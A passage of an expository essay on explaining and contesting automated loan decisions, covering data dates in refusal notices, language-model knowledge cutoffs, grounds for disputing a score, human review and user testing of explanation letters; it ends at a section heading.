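- **"Two missed payments."** She sees that the lender counted the bank's error, but she may think that the bank never corrected it. She might then complain to the bank or the credit bureau, which have nothing left to fix.
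- **"Payment history, from a file dated August 2025."** She can tell that the file is older than the correction, but not whether the mistaken entry was in it or counted against her.
- **"Two missed payments, from a file dated August 2025."** She can see that the correction is missing and that the lender is the one holding the old copy.

So the notice needs both the recorded value and the date. A calendar date is better than "14 months ago", which becomes wrong if she reads the notice months later. The month of each missed payment would help too, because she could match it to the bank's letter.

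A single date for the whole letter could mislead her if the facts came from different places. If the lender took her card use from a statement that she sent with her application, that figure is new even though the payment record is old. The list of reasons could therefore read:

> 1. Your credit file shows two missed payments, in March and May 2025. Our copy of the file is from August 2025, so it does not include later payments or corrections.
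> 2. You are using 85% of your credit card limit, according to the statement you sent us in October 2026.

The lender could also avoid the problem by getting a new file before it decides. It might do so if it had to print "August 2025" on a letter sent in October 2026.

### Who has to state a date?

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses somebody partly because of a credit report to disclose the credit score it used. According to a Federal Reserve summary, the notice must also give the range of possible scores, the key factors that lowered the score and the date the score was created. The date requirement comes from a list in the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, which doesn't include the date of the records behind the score.

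This rule could make things worse for the applicant. The statute defines a credit score broadly, as a number from a statistical tool that a lender uses to predict behaviour such as default, so an American lender's own 0.23 might count. The model produced that number when she applied, so the notice would then show a date from this month, which she could easily mistake for the date of the data. If the lender had instead used a bureau's score stored with the old file, the notice would have shown a date in August 2025, warning her that the data were old.

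Other American rules require current data but don't require anyone to tell the person their date. According to the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, a bureau that reports damaging public records about a job applicant must either tell her that it is doing so and who is receiving them, or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. A record of an arrest or a tax lien counts as up to date if the report gives its current public status. A neighbouring section covers investigative reports, which draw on interviews about a person's character. A bureau can reuse negative information from such a report only if it verifies the information again or received it within the previous three months, although public records are exempt. This three-month limit doesn't apply to the lender's file, which would exceed it by 11 months.

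Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It sets no maximum age for the data and doesn't require controllers to include the data's date in an explanation. The applicant could argue that the loan decision made a newer file necessary, but only if she knew how old the file was.

Official guidance calls for related information but not for dates. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, part of the British guidance on explaining AI decisions, advises organisations to tell people which data went into decisions about them and where the data came from, so that they can challenge mistakes. It treats up-to-date data as part of showing that a system is fair, but it doesn't list a date among the things people should be told about their own cases. The Colorado Department of Law's draft would give people the system's version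 number, but few of them could use it to work out when the system last changed. The draft would also have developers describe the categories of their training data to the organisations that use their systems, but that provision doesn't mention when the data end.

One of Colorado's sample notices tells a cardholder that her debt is going to collections because of an inference from her location, credit score and payment history. It gives the exact day the bank will refer the account, but no date for the payment history.

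### A chatbot's knowledge cutoff

Developers often publish a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Researchers have found that a model's answers do not reliably reflect events up to that date or indicate when the model lacks information about later ones, though a lay user might reasonably assume they do both.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a source, which is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. To find the effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted the words of each version. Models predict familiar text better, so the version a model predicts best is the one it learned most thoroughly.

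The developers of one model, RedPajamas, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but the model's knowledge was closest to the Wikipedia of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this text came from general copies of the web, which contain old pages even when the copy is new. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss pages that differ only slightly, so the model may be trained on several old versions of an article and only one new one.

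For New York Times articles, by contrast, the effective cutoffs of the models Cheng and colleagues tested matched the end of the web data. This makes sense, because a news article mostly stays as it is, while an encyclopedia page or a tax rule changes and its old versions stay online. They give the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. The models they tested were small, open ones from 2024 or earlier. Their method also compares sources, so it doesn't directly show that cutoffs differ by subject.

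Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested how recent models' information about the news is. They asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025 and identified the dates after which its answers became markedly worse. They compared these dates with the cutoff the developer stated and the cutoff the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drop in knowledge |
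|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | Partial in February 2023, almost complete in December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | First drop in February 2023, last in September 2023 |

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the dates don't apply to current systems. But the dates show that a model's own answer about its cutoff can be years off, and that its knowledge may become sparser long before the cutoff. When asked about the period after its measured cutoff, gpt-oss-120b declined to answer only 32% of the questions and attempted the rest.

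Some evidence suggests that the cutoff also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on American economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on data from after mid-2021, whereas its last drop on news questions came more than two years later. The two studies used different kinds of questions and scoring, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a model that can answer questions about news from 2023 may not be able to answer questions about share prices from that year.

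Asking the model whether it knows a particular fact doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5's measured cutoff matched the stated one, September 2024, but the model understated what it knew. It answered that it knew only 38% of all the facts, yet chose the correct answer to 76% of the questions that remained after Qian and colleagues had controlled for easy guesses. Two smaller models overstated what they knew. They answered that they knew about 70% of the facts but got only 36% or 37% right, where guessing would have given 27%.

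The researchers also told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date. The rate at which it claimed to know the outcomes fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. A chatbot's statement that its answer is "based on data up to March" is therefore weak evidence of which data it used. The developer has to supply the date, preferably after testing the chatbot on the relevant subject.

### What web search changes

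A stated cutoff date helps only someone who realises that the answer could have changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. The answer used outdated, less protective American thresholds and omitted that 15 had become the European Union's limit under rules from February 2024. It also didn't indicate that its information might be old. A worker reading it would have little reason to think about dates, because the question seems to be about medicine.

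A chatbot with web search could have found the newer rules. But Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may fail to detect that a question depends on the date and so not search, or it may search and retrieve incomplete results. Search results can also contradict what the model learned in training, which *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a knowledge conflict. The paper describes a chatbot that first answers that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54. If the chatbot resolves such a conflict without mentioning it, the user can't tell whether the answer came from the web page or from older training data.

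An answer that uses both should therefore date them separately. The car buyer's system might write:

> The price comparison uses six advertisements found on 5 October 2026. The repair costs come from older training data and may be too low. A garage can give you a current price.

He can see from the date of the search that the comparison is recent, and he can use the links to check whether the cars are still for sale. He also learns which figure to ask the garage about.

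### Do people use the dates?

None of the studies described here tested whether lay users notice or act on a cutoff date, a "last updated" label or the date of a source. The closest evidence is about other labels, and it gives some reason for caution.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. Participants who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less, perhaps because sceptical people are more likely to check. A date could similarly reassure readers who never compare it with anything.

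Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts, some with an undated disclaimer. The disclaimer's position and prominence made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its influence at 3.40 when it was bold and at the end, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so these ratings are weak evidence of how disclaimers affect people.

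Dates are therefore useful mostly because people can check them against their own records. The applicant can compare "August 2025" with the date on her bank's letter, which she can't do with a warning that the data may be incomplete. To reduce the risk of false reassurance, the lender should keep the words "so it does not include later payments or corrections" beside the date. Otherwise the applicant would have to work out why the date matters.

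## Giving a person grounds and a route to contest a decision

The applicant can now compare the lender's letter with her bank's and see that the lender counted a missed payment that was the bank's mistake. That is enough for her to dispute the decision. To succeed, she has to show that the mistake changed the result and reach someone at the lender who can reverse the decision.

### What she has to prove

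Freiesleben and colleagues put their definition of an epistemically correct decision into symbols. Adapted to the loan, the lender's own rule requires one thing and the lender does another:

- The rule: approve if p(x) is below 0.20.
- The practice: approve if p̂(x̃) is below 0.20.

Here x is her true data, and p(x) is the share of people with those data who default. The lender knows neither, so it uses x̃, the data in its file, and p̂, its model's estimate. Its decision can therefore be wrong because of errors in the file, the model, or both. But these errors may be too small to move her across the limit, so proving an error does not prove that the decision was wrong.

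Freiesleben and colleagues rank what a person might be able to prove in four levels, with the strongest at the top:

| Level | What it means | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged what she would do | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from her true data and the lender's limit | Her true risk is below 0.20 |
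| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for somebody with similar data | The lender wrongly refuses or approves an applicant much like her |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for somebody with similar data | The model gives 0.30 to an applicant whose true risk is 0.25 |

Only the top two levels are grounds for reversing her refusal. The bottom level helps her very little by itself, since nearly every model makes some errors. The top level is mostly impossible to establish, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she didn't get. In practice she has to aim for the middle level, epistemic contestability.

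This approach holds the lender to its own rule, so someone who thinks a limit of 0.20 is too strict, or that a lender shouldn't consider how long people have lived at their address, needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that restriction because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can't easily reject its own standard in a negotiation without awkwardness.

### How far do ordinary explanations get her?

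Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions by revealing which facts the decisions depended on. Selbst and Barocas argued in more detail in 2018 that readers can use common sense to check a model. On their account, if an explanation conflicts with what a reader knows about lending, the conflict is a sign that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues set out this argument and then criticise it.

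This can certainly happen. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, on a public data set of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree refused one applicant who asked for 1,344, and it would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't make anyone a better risk. (The tree was a poor one, right about 68% of the time on data where approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

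Two requests that differ by 38 should get the same answer, so this applicant could prove that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the wrong one may be the approval.

In a simplified version of one of their counterexamples, a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles the true chance of every weak applicant. An applicant whose true chance is 20% gets an estimate of 40%, so the lender refuses him. His neighbour's true chance is 26%, so she gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. He can fairly complain that they are nearly alike, but the lender's mistake was to approve her, since her true chance is also below 50%.

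Feature attributions prove even less, because a model can weigh a factor in the wrong direction without changing any nearby decision. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance for people whose true chance is 60%, and a 60% chance for people whose true chance is 70%. It ranks the two groups backwards but is still right to approve both if the cutoff is below 60%. The reader's common sense can also be wrong. For example, a very high income may go with irregular self-employment, and a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

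Freiesleben and colleagues are right about explanations that a person can compare only with her intuitions, but an explanation that she can compare with a document is much stronger. Suppose the lender had written, "If your file had shown one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved this loan." That sentence and the bank's letter would together prove her whole case, and it is an ordinary counterfactual of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. But the lender chooses which counterfactual to give. It doesn't know that the entry is wrong, so it has no particular reason to choose this one, and in fact it chose one about her card use.

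A counterfactual can also be enough for a complaint of discrimination, though Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside. Huang and Grote think that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might by itself entitle someone to demand that an employer revoke its decision. Usually a person needs more. They discuss Kyle Behm, a real applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To say that the test was why they rejected him, he needed the counterfactual that a better score would have got him an interview. He also had to establish that his illness explained the score and that the illness didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

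The best argument for ordinary explanations is that they show people where to look for grounds to contest a decision. Under Huang and Grote's lower standard of evidence, that is sometimes enough to start a review. The applicant who was 38 short of approval deserves a review, even though it may go against him.

### Correcting the entry

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The most straightforward is proof that the lender used incorrect data. Files can contain duplicate entries, outdated job details, or court records of someone else with the same name. The person affected often can't see these errors because she knows only the data she supplied.

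The applicant sends the lender the bank's letter. The lender changes two missed payments to one and reruns the same model with everything else unchanged. The model returns 0.19, which is under the limit, so the lender's own rule requires it to approve her.

Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is correct, so the lender might reply that its model is imperfect and 0.19 doesn't prove that her true risk is below 0.20. But the lender relied on the same model when it returned 0.23, so it can hardly reject the 0.19 for that reason.

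A better reply would be that the rest of the file is also 14 months old. If the lender replaces the whole file instead of one entry, the new copy might show a payment she missed in 2026, and the estimate could rise again. She can't reasonably object, since she is asking for a decision based on accurate data. In this case nothing else has changed, and the new file also gives an estimate of 0.19.

If the corrected file had returned 0.21, the refusal would stand even though the entry was wrong. She would still want the lender to correct its copy before she applied again.

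### When equally accurate models disagree

Even if both missed payments on file were real, the applicant could still ask whether the refusal depended on which model the lender happened to build. Developers make many choices that have little to do with lending, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity.

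The lender's data scientists train four more models in the same way as the one it uses. The models are about equally accurate, but the new ones estimate her risk at 0.17, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.23 from the original. Two of the five would approve her.

Nobody knows which answer is correct, but the disagreement means that at least two of the five models are wrong about her. The three that refuse her are wrong if she should get the loan, and the two that approve her are wrong if she shouldn't. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that the chance that a model built this way gets a person's case wrong is at least the share of models in the smaller group, here 0.4. With only five models, this is a rough estimate, and small sets tend to make it too low.

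That figure measures how unreliable the lender's method is for her, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If four of the five models approved her and the lender happened to use the one that refused her, she would have a better complaint, yet the floor would drop to 0.2. The floor can also never rise above 0.5, so by itself it can't show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right.

Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as evidence that can warrant reversing a decision. In the loan case, it seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it, because most of the models still refuse her. The reviewer's next step should depend on how widely the estimates vary. If they all lie between 0.17 and 0.24, she is a borderline applicant. If they ran from 0.05 to 0.50, the lender would have learned that it can tell little about people like her from its data, and it should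 look for other evidence.

Agreement among the models isn't proof either, because all five could have refused her because of the bank's mistaken entry. The theorem therefore assumes accurate data. The lender also has to draw the models at random and without looking at her file, or it could pick ones that agree.

Multiplicity matters less where people actually weigh a score against other evidence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomized field experiment in selective college admissions, in which models often disagreed about individual applicants. Which model's score the reviewers saw hardly changed their decisions. A rejected student there would therefore have little basis for a challenge if she showed that another model would have scored her higher. The same evidence would help the loan applicant more, because her refusal followed directly from her score.

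### A fact the model never saw

A decision can follow correctly from everything in the file and still be bad because the file is missing something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call the missing information overruling evidence. Their example is a student whose professor accuses her of cheating. She can produce her notes, drafts and the document's version history, and a sensible professor will consider them even though the detection software didn't.

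The loan applicant might have signed a contract for a permanent, better-paid job that starts next month. The model uses her present income, so its recommendation does not reflect the new job.

The justification is an old principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender that uses extra information will on average make no more wrong decisions than one that doesn't, provided both make the best possible use of the information they have. A reviewer reading a job contract may not use it nearly that well. The theorem also assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone, whether it helps or hurts their case, whereas people who appeal will send what helps them. The reviewer should therefore ask obvious follow-up questions, such as whether the new job has a probation period.

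No model can calculate how the contract changes her 0.23, so she has to explain why it makes enough of a difference, and the outcome is partly negotiated. Overruling evidence is therefore the least predictable of her grounds. It is strongest where the model is weak or her estimate is uncertain, and Freiesleben and colleagues say lenders should be most willing to listen in those cases.

An explanation can help a person find evidence for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan. A hospital's model classifies him as at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would have given a different answer if he weren't vegan. The likely reason is that vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. So the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual explanation leads him to this argument,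 but only because he already knows a fair amount about iron.

### A right to test the decision

At present the applicant depends on the lender to rerun the model with the corrected entry. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving people a right to run such tests themselves, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. This would let the applicant choose which question to test, a choice the lender makes when it gives a counterfactual explanation.

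A person would have about 30 days after a decision against them to ask for access to a test version of the system. The organisation would have to use the model that made the decision, even if it had since replaced that model. The person could submit up to about 50 altered versions of their application and see the score for each, but not how the model works. If the organisation had lost the old version, the adjudicator could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the organisation.

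Stewart's example is Maria, aged 58, whom an AI hiring screen rejects with a score of 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. Changing only her name raises it to 0.58. He proposes that any of these results should give a person grounds for appeal:

- the change turns a rejection into an acceptance
- it moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points
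- it moves her by more than 5 points when she is already within 10 points of the threshold
- at least three changes produce effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination

The employer wouldn't automatically lose. It would have to give a legitimate reason for the difference.

These criteria make sense for changes that shouldn't matter, such as a name, and Stewart wants regulators to define which changes those are. But they don't apply directly to a credit file. Lowering the applicant's card use to 60% in a test turns the refusal into an approval, but that isn't evidence of a mistake, because high card use is a legitimate reason to refuse her. Changing two missed payments to one is evidence of a mistake only because she can prove that she missed just one. A test can show that a fact was decisive, but she needs something else to show that the lender had the fact wrong or shouldn't have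 used it.

Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, based on the limits of single counterfactuals. A person can have several suspicions, and one explanation can't settle them all. For example, a woman who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but have got one if she had been a white man. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With six yes-or-no characteristics, there are 63 combinations besides her own, which exceeds Stewart's limit.

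They also doubt that people will know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. They propose a case worker who would know what to ask from knowing the law, the field and earlier disputes. Stewart would have a standard set of tests run automatically, followed by a report in plain language. The loan applicant needs less help than Behm or Stewart because she already knows what to test from a dated letter that gives the number of missed payments.

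Stewart supports his proposal with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. In four cases, people received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four failed.

Those figures can't show that a right to test would help people win, even though they look overwhelming. Stewart warns that lawyers turn away cases they can't prove and that people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. He also classified all the cases alone, and in borderline ones he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Some cases may therefore count as having evidence because they were strong. He also makes a simpler and better argument for the right, that nobody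 should lose merely because the other side holds all the means of checking.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

If people can see how a model responds, they may learn to manipulate it. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off are best placed to manipulate it. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a model, and that American civil rights groups have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 without the testing breaking down.

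The query limit would protect the model as a whole, but not the applicant's own thresholds. She could find how far her card use must fall, to the nearest percentage point, in about seven queries by halving the range each time. If a hundred applicants pooled their results, they would have 5,000 results. Whether this is harmful depends on the factor. An applicant can lower her card use by paying off debt, but also by getting a higher card limit, which leaves her debt unchanged. A lender that fears gaming therefore has some reason to use factors that are hard to improve without becoming a better risk.

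Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart suggests unannounced audits, and penalties like those for carmakers that rig emissions tests.

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to open-ended testing than to correcting a file. Huang and Grote cite research showing that people can reconstruct a model, or infer sensitive information, from enough of its outputs. Limiting the number of queries reduces that risk but also makes it harder to find the right evidence. Huang and Grote don't claim to have solved this problem. But rerunning one application with one corrected entry reveals only a single number, so protecting the model isn't a plausible reason for a lender to refuse.

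The costs differ in the same way. A rerun is almost free once someone has checked the bank's letter. Extra models are expensive to build, particularly if each has to meet the same fairness standards as the original, but the lender can use one set for all its applicants. Case workers and human reviewers have to be paid for each case. Stewart estimates that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. He bases this partly on American credit reporting, where about 4% of consumers dispute an entry each year and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. His estimate may be low, because checking an entry is simpler than keeping every old model working.

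Freiesleben and colleagues answer the cost objection by questioning whether an organisation that can't afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all. That is persuasive for a mortgage or a welfare benefit, but for small purchases, the lender would probably just stop offering credit. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but they point out that under cheaper alternatives, where an independent body certifies models and individuals get no information, nobody can notice a mistake in a particular applicant's file.

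### Who should review the decision?

A challenge can fail even when she has good evidence. Stewart describes three further ways this can happen: there is no forum to hear the challenge, the forum has no standards for deciding it, or she wins and nothing changes. In the last case, the lender might accept the bank's letter and correct its copy, but leave the refusal in place.

People generally want a human to review an algorithm's decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because a human seems easier to influence. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human reviewers. This is a reason to expect demand for human review, but it doesn't show that humans review decisions more accurately, and if deserving applicants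 can influence a reviewer, undeserving ones can too.

Adding a human reviewer is probably not enough. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that humans often perform badly at reviewing an algorithm's output. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness, who says that human overseers often have many cases and little time. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed submissions that raised the possibility of bias, delay and cost, and the difficulty of reviewing decisions on a large scale. *Contestability on the Margins*, based on interviews about public services in the United States and India, found that neither an explanation nor a human reviewer was enough for people who feared the consequences of complaining or lacked access to legal knowledge.

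Lenders can give reviewers more time by letting the model handle routine applications and using people only for appeals. But mistakes against people who never appeal then go uncorrected. A lender could catch some of these mistakes by also sending reviewers borderline refusals, or cases in which its models disagree.

The kind of review should depend on what the applicant is challenging:

| Her ground | What she sends | What the lender does | What should follow |
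|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong entry | The bank's letter | Checks the letter, corrects the file and reruns the model | Approval if the estimate is below 0.20 |
| Models that disagree | A request for the lender's results | Reports how many models would approve her | A person reviews the application |
| A fact the model never saw | Her new job contract | A reviewer judges how much it changes her risk | A decision with reasons that address the contract |

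Correcting a wrong entry takes very little human judgement. Someone has to decide whether the bank's letter is genuine, and the lender's rule then determines the outcome. Giving the reviewer discretion here could hurt the applicant, because he might decide that 0.19 is still too close to the limit, although the lender approves other people at 0.19. The job contract does call for human judgement. Rerunning the model would only return 0.23 again, so she needs a reviewer who can depart from the model's result.

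The person reviewing the decision should have the file the model used, a fresh copy of that file, everything the applicant sent and the results of any reruns. A reviewer who sees only the score and the original reasons is likely to repeat them. The reviewer also needs the authority to approve the loan and the independence that Colorado's draft rules call for.

Deadlines should differ too. Colorado's draft allows 45 days for an answer, which may be reasonable for weighing new evidence but is far too long for changing one number and running a model, especially if she needs the 8,000 euros this month.

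The lender could put all this at the end of its letter:

> If you think this decision is wrong, you can tell us by 30 November 2026. You do not need a special form. If our information about you is wrong, you can send us something that shows this, such as a letter from your bank. We will correct it, run the same model again and tell you the new result within five working days. If the result is within our limit, we will approve the loan. If we did not consider something important, you can send us that too. A member of staff who did not make the first decision, and who has the power to change it, will read it and reply with reasons within 30 days. You can also ask us what the result would have been if a fact about you had been different. Asking will not affect your credit record or any future application.

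Without the promise to approve the loan, the lender could correct the file and still make her apply again. The last sentence is for people who would otherwise say nothing for fear of making things worse, and the lender must not print that promise unless it can keep it.

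## Testing whether people understand or only trust the system more

The letter now gives the applicant the reasons, the age of the data and a way to object, but the lender doesn't yet know whether anyone can use it. Before sending the letter, the lender can test drafts on people outside the company by asking them questions that have right and wrong answers.

### Tasks that measure understanding

The most common task is forward simulation, in which a person sees the details of a new case, with or without an explanation, and predicts what the system will output. In *CoAX* (2026), as in most such tests, the right answer is the system's output, even if it is a mistake. A reader of the loan letter would predict whether the lender's model would approve somebody, not whether that person would repay.

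A related task, counterfactual simulation, comes in two versions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), people see one case and its result, then predict the result after a given change. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people have to find a change that produces a different result, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

A test of understanding should ask people to restate the AI's reason in their own words as well as predict its decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts and highlighted the stretches that a simulated AI had supposedly used to classify them. Participants predicted whether the AI would put each chart in class A or class B, in 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 test rounds without it. Some participants who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when the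 researchers asked what the AI had used.

None of these tasks shows whether a reader would notice a wrong fact, so the tester has to plant one in the letter. Some readers get the letter with a folder of the applicant's papers, one of which contradicts it. Others need a folder that agrees with the letter, because someone who objects to everything would find every planted error.

A reader might also notice the contradiction and explain it away. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that let learners keep an oversimplified understanding. An applicant who remembers missing one payment but reads that they missed two might assume the lender is counting a late fee. The test should therefore ask readers both what they noticed and what they would do.

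Questionnaires measure how people feel about the system and the explanation. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works" from 1 to 7. Satisfaction scales collect similar ratings of the explanation. Trust questionnaires often combine several things. The one used in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) has separate parts for how competent the system seems, how understandable and predictable it seems, and how much people trust it overall. Ratings of understandability come close to measuring whether people feel they understand the system, so a higher "trust" score may only mean that people feel better informed.

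### A test for the loan notice

The lender could recruit 400 adults with no training in lending or AI and ask them to imagine that they are the applicant. Half would read the new letter, and the comparison group would read the passable letter, which names the factors but gives no figures. Both letters end with the same paragraph on how to object, so any difference between the groups comes from the explanation of the decision.

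Within each half, 100 people get a folder with the bank's letter, which admits that it recorded the May 2025 payment as missed by mistake. The other 100 get a folder in which the bank confirms both missed payments. Everyone answers these questions in order:

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What, if anything, would you do after reading this letter? | With the bank's admission in the folder: send it to the lender | Finding the error without a hint |
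| 2. In your own words, why did the lender refuse the loan? | Missed payments and high card use, with no invented reasons | Restating the reason |
| 3. If your card use had been 50% and everything else the same, would the lender have approved the loan? | Yes | Predicting the effect of a change |
| 4. Another applicant also has two missed payments. Will this lender refuse him? | You can't tell from the letter | Not turning one case into a rule |
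| 5. What does "23" count? | Applicants out of 100 with this result who the model predicts will not repay | Reading the risk correctly |
| 6. Is any fact in the letter wrong? If so, which? | One missed payment, or nothing, depending on the folder | Finding the error with a hint |

Question 1 has to come first, because question 6 reveals that there might be a mistake, and real applicants don't get that hint. Only readers of the new letter should answer questions 3 and 5, because the passable letter doesn't contain the answers and comparing the groups on those questions wouldn't be useful.

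The lender should write down its pass mark before it sees any results. A reasonable one would be:

- At least 80% of the new letter's readers answer each of questions 2 to 5 correctly.
- At least 70 of the 100 who have the new letter and the bank's admission answer question 1 correctly.
- That number is at least 20 higher than the number for the passable letter.
- No more than 10 of the 100 who have the new letter and a folder without an error dispute the payment record.

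These figures are a judgement, and a lender might set them higher for mortgages. But each question needs its own pass mark, since a reader who gets five out of six right scores 83% and may still have missed the bank's mistake. The groups need to be fairly large. If 70 of 100 readers find the error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%, and with 20 readers the range would be far wider. Whoever marks the written answers shouldn't know which letter the reader had.

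Even if paid readers pass the test, real applicants may not understand the letter. Applicants might do worse because nobody is paying them to read to the end, or better because they remember their own payments. Failing is more informative, because if paid readers can't find the error with the right document in front of them, a worried applicant who has to look for that document probably won't either.

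Satisfaction scores can't replace this test because a reader who misses the mistake has no reason to be dissatisfied. The passable letter is short and clear, so a reader could honestly rate it seven out of seven without ever learning how many missed payments the lender counted.

### Empty explanations

People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains almost no information, such as "We refused your application because it did not meet our requirements." Researchers call these explanations placebic. The idea goes back to 1978, when the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that people would accept an uninformative reason for a small inconvenience. People noticed whether they were given a reason, but didn't think carefully about its content unless something prompted them to.

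In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested real and empty explanations in a system that recommended healthy choices. Both made the system seem more trustworthy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews later experiments, whose results varied more. In one, empty explanations greatly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only if people believed that a human had written them. In a third, meaningful and meaningless highlighting on images led to different levels of confidence, so people sometimes notice that an explanation is empty.

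Shymanski and his co-authors then measured both satisfaction and learning. They asked 189 American adults to choose the age at which people in invented households should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money in total. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. One group got no explanation, another got empty explanations that repeated known facts, and the rest got useful explanations based on how the calculation worked. Everyone then did ten new scenarios without help.

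Participants found the empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, but those who got the useful ones made significantly smaller errors on the new scenarios. A satisfaction survey alone would not have shown this difference. The advantage of useful explanations over no explanation was less certain. It was significant for the bonus payments, which treated all errors of four years or more alike, but not for the average error. Seeing the right answer ten times may have taught people much of what they needed, even without an explanation.

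### The illusion of understanding

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the classic 2002 work on the illusion of explanatory depth by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People felt they knew how things such as bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the mechanism in detail. Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI in 2021. After reading explanations of individual outputs, people felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting what it would do in new cases. They rated their own understanding lower after taking this prediction test.

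The lender should therefore ask readers to rate how well they understand the letter, both before question 1 and after question 6. A large drop in their ratings would suggest that the letter had led them to think they understood it better than they did.

Such ratings may be least useful when the explanation is wrong. Baer and colleagues showed four groups charts with highlighting that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part the AI had used. The 70% and 55% groups predicted the AI's output less well than the 100% group did, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis, people's self-ratings correlated with their performance only in the 100% group. If this holds more widely, a lender can't find out that its explanations are wrong by asking people whether they understood them.

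Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. So an explanation still needs to be tested on people after it has been checked for faithfulness to the model.

### What a correlation with trust can show

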